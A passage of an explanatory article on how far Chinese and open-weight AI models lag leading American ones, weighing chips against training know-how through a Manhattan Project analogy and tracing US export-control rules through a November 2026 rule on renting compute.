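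The calculation also predicts that the lag will grow. If the leader's compute grows fourfold a year and the follower's only 2.3-fold, a tenfold gap becomes about 17-fold after a year, and the time needed to match the leader rises from 15 months to 18. Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening".

Most measurements since then do not show this. AISI found that open-weight models were six to ten months behind in hacking until GLM-5.2 cut the lag to four to seven. Nathan Lambert, in the newsletter Interconnects, thought that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, had cut the general gap to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine. Epoch AI's average lag for open-weight models did rise, from three months for 2023–2025 to four in early 2026, but a change that small could easily come from the timing of a few releases.

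### Have followers waited for chips?

The Soviet Union had a working bomb design years before it had plutonium. The closest AI equivalent would be a developer that knew how to build a better model but lacked the chips to train it.

In the best-documented case of AI developers catching up, they had enough chips but had to work out the training method. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI published little about how it had trained o1, but several other developers had reasoning models within months, some using several times less compute.

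Amazon is a second reason for doubt. American export rules do not limit its supply of chips, yet Raschka found its best open-weight model about three months further behind than Moonshot's. Amazon may have put less effort into its open-weight models, but chips can't explain the difference. Elon Musk's company xAI also had plenty of compute but not the best method. It used an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4 in 2025, nearly eight times the estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out a month later and scored slightly higher. Both estimates are speculative, but Epoch AI also considers Grok 4 inefficient for its size.

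Know-how is harder to separate from chips in AI than from fissile material in a bomb program. AI developers find out which methods work by running experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. A shortage of chips can therefore delay the discovery of a method. Similarly, French metallurgists could not begin work on the bomb's core until the first plutonium arrived.

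Followers also behave as though they are short of chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported in May that Chinese customers had reserved much of the compute that large cloud companies were building in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, on contracts of five to seven years. These contracts were legal, and would have been even for data centers in the United States. Tang and Tran point out that renting had by then become the easiest way around the chip controls.

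AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) summarizes an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have also reached China itself. At about one kilowatt per H100, that equals roughly 1.5 million H100s, or more if many of the chips are newer. These purchases suggest that Chinese companies expect compute to limit them, just as the Manhattan Project's heavy spending on several plants suggests that its managers expected to wait for material.

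### What the American rules changed

ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) and law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describe the main changes.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US government requires licenses for advanced chips going to China |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing worldwide and adds controls on some model weights |
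| May 2025 | A new administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule |
| December 2025 | President Trump allows sales of Nvidia's H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government |
| January 2026 | Officials start deciding H200 license applications case by case |
| 19 November 2026 | A new rule restricts renting to Chinese companies and formally withdraws most of the Diffusion Rule |

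The November rule requires a license for advanced chips if the exporter knows that they will go to a data center that supplies Chinese companies with more compute than about 760 H100s provide. At the speed assumed earlier for such chips, a customer just under the limit would need about a year to train a model like DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The rule also adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials feared that buyers there would pass chips on to China. Data centers already serving Chinese companies above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a license or stop serving them.

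The same rule removed the export category that the Diffusion Rule had created for model weights. The United States now has tighter restrictions than before on the chips used to train a model, but it no longer controls the trained model, which anyone can copy.

It is too early to see the rule's effect on the lag. Companies had already trained the models they released this fall when the rule took effect, and Epoch AI assumes a training run takes about three months, so any slowdown would probably not appear before the spring of 2027. The effect of earlier changes is also unclear. Chinese models stayed an average of seven months behind while sales were restricted, but no one knows how far behind they would have been with free access to chips. If chips do matter, the controls may have kept the lag from being even shorter.

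China's own chip industry could eventually make US export controls less important. Nvidia stopped selling AI chips to China in November even though it had American approval, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). In the investment column *U.S. Export Controls Create a $70 Billion Opening for Nvidia's Chinese Competitors*, Castellano (2026) argues that the controls have given the Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon a market. However, Epoch AI expects the gap between the US and China to narrow little in the next two or three years, partly because China will struggle to increase chip production quickly. It is much less sure about the years after that.

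### One copy or a million

The measured lags show when a follower first matches a leading model, the equivalent of a first bomb, but not how many copies of its model it can run. A few copies are enough for some kinds of hacking. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that developers had published but not yet sent to users into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each, which doesn't require a large data center. Epoch AI also found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card match the leading models of a year earlier or less.

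A company with ten times the compute of a rival can run about ten times as many copies of an equally good model, an advantage in work that needs many copies. When the Soviet Union matched the American plutonium bomb in 1949, it was still far behind in number, because the United States already had about 170 bombs. Epoch AI suggests that leading companies will increasingly use their own models to speed up AI research. If so, a follower with fewer copies doing research could fall further behind in ability, even if the ratio of its chips to the leader's stays the same.

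That ratio may get worse. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much as in the quarter before. That is more than the 1.5 million H100s that the SemiAnalysis estimate implies for all restricted chips in China, unless most of those chips are newer models. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may respond to the November rule by training at home and running their models abroad. They would then use their scarce domestic chips to develop a new ability and rely on foreign data centers to offer it to large numbers of users.
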